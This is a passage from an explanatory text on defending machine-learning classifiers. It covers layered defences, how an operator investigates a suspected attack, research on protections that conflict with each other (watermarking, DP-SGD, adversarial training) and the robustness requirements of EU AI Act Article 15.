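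In a face-recognition lock, a depth sensor can reject a flat photo that fools the camera. If a printed pattern fools the camera 20% of the time and the sensor independently misses 5% of fakes, the lock opens in 1% of attempts. A realistic mask might fool both, so the maker has to test the camera and sensor together.

Facebook's spam filter has several layers. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that the first layers stop bulk attacks by spammers, and that deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which action triggered the filter. This delay makes it much harder to find an evasive input by trial and error.

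### When something goes wrong

An operator who suspects an attack should first save the inputs, scores, decisions and model version, before an update or a routine deletion removes them. Running a saved input through a clean copy of the same model then narrows down the cause:

- If the clean copy gives a different score from the log, someone may have altered the running model, the answer or the log. Software faults can have the same effect.
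- If the scores match but the final decision was wrong for that score, the threshold or the program that applies it may be at fault.
- If both match, the model itself made the mistake. It may be an evasion, an ordinary error, or the result of poisoned training data, and the operator has to look for related inputs and compare earlier versions of the model.

Meanwhile, the operator can limit the damage without shutting down the whole service. The bank could phone every customer whose payment resembles the suspicious ones. The lock maker could send its locks a signed setting that requires a code as well as a face. Some locks may be offline, though, so it also needs a way to warn their owners.

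Afterwards, the inputs belong in the tests for future versions. Better records would also make surveys more informative.

### Protections that get in each other's way

Protections that work separately may not work together. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 models to test combinations. These included a watermark with DP-SGD, the usual method of differentially private training, and the same watermark with adversarial training. The watermark consisted of 100 secret images deliberately given wrong labels.

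| Dataset | Watermark labels learned | The same, with DP-SGD | Robust accuracy with adversarial training | The same, with a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97% | 36% | 95% | 88% |
| Clothing images | 99% | 30% | 69% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 12% | 82% | 65% |

DP-SGD conflicts with the watermark because the watermark works only if the model memorizes the secret images, and DP-SGD limits what the model can learn from any one example. Adversarial training leaves the watermark intact but becomes less effective. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the watermark's wrongly labeled images make it easier for an attacker to find a change that leads to a wrong label.

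They count a drop of more than 30 percentage points in watermark accuracy as a conflict, but 30% accuracy can still be good evidence, since the chance that an unrelated model would match so many labels is about one in 40 million. On CIFAR-10, however, the watermark is useless because an unrelated model would match 12 or more labels about 30% of the time. The CIFAR-10 model was also only 38% accurate on ordinary images, so few operators would want to deploy it.

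Radioactive data is a different kind of mark. The owner of a dataset slightly changes some of its images, so that a model trained on them later shows a measurable bias toward the changed versions. This bias almost disappeared under adversarial training, which replaces every image with an altered one. Dataset inference, which looks for traces of the owner's training data, worked with both DP-SGD and adversarial training. But it also gave false positives for models that Szyller and Asokan had trained on separate data from the same source.

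Training on the secret images separately, without the other protection, helped resolve the conflict with DP-SGD but barely helped with adversarial training. With DP-SGD, it restored the watermark to 97% on MNIST, 99% on the clothing images, and 67% on CIFAR-10. The secret images then have no privacy guarantee, which matters little if they contain nothing private.

Protections added by different companies can also conflict. An operator might buy training data that contains radioactive marks, use a training service that adds a watermark, and then ask for adversarial training. Unless the suppliers disclose what they have added, the operator may not understand why the model is less robust than expected.

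*SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) conjectures that overfitting and memorization explain many of the unintended effects that a defense against one risk has on other risks. This fits the finding that adversarial training makes membership inference easier. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for measuring these interactions, notes that adversarial training can also make a model less fair.

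Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten protections form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) offers a flowchart for predicting conflicts before training. The flowchart checks three or more protections in pairs, so it could miss a problem that appears only when all of them are present. It also doesn't account for the combined loss of accuracy. An operator can use it to rule out bad combinations, but still has to test the final model with all the chosen protections switched on.

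### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require some protection for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their use, and must state their accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

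These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026.

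Many classifiers fall outside Article 15. The Act lists judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but exempts detecting financial fraud. The bank's payment filter is therefore not high-risk under that entry, although a model that decides who gets a loan would be.

Article 15 sets no perturbation budget and no minimum robust accuracy, so providers need standards that define what counts as appropriate. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the rules apply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a cybersecurity standard for AI systems, prEN 18282. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

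ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. It gives guidance rather than requirements, so operators can use it to look for gaps in their protections, but following it would not by itself establish compliance with Article 15.
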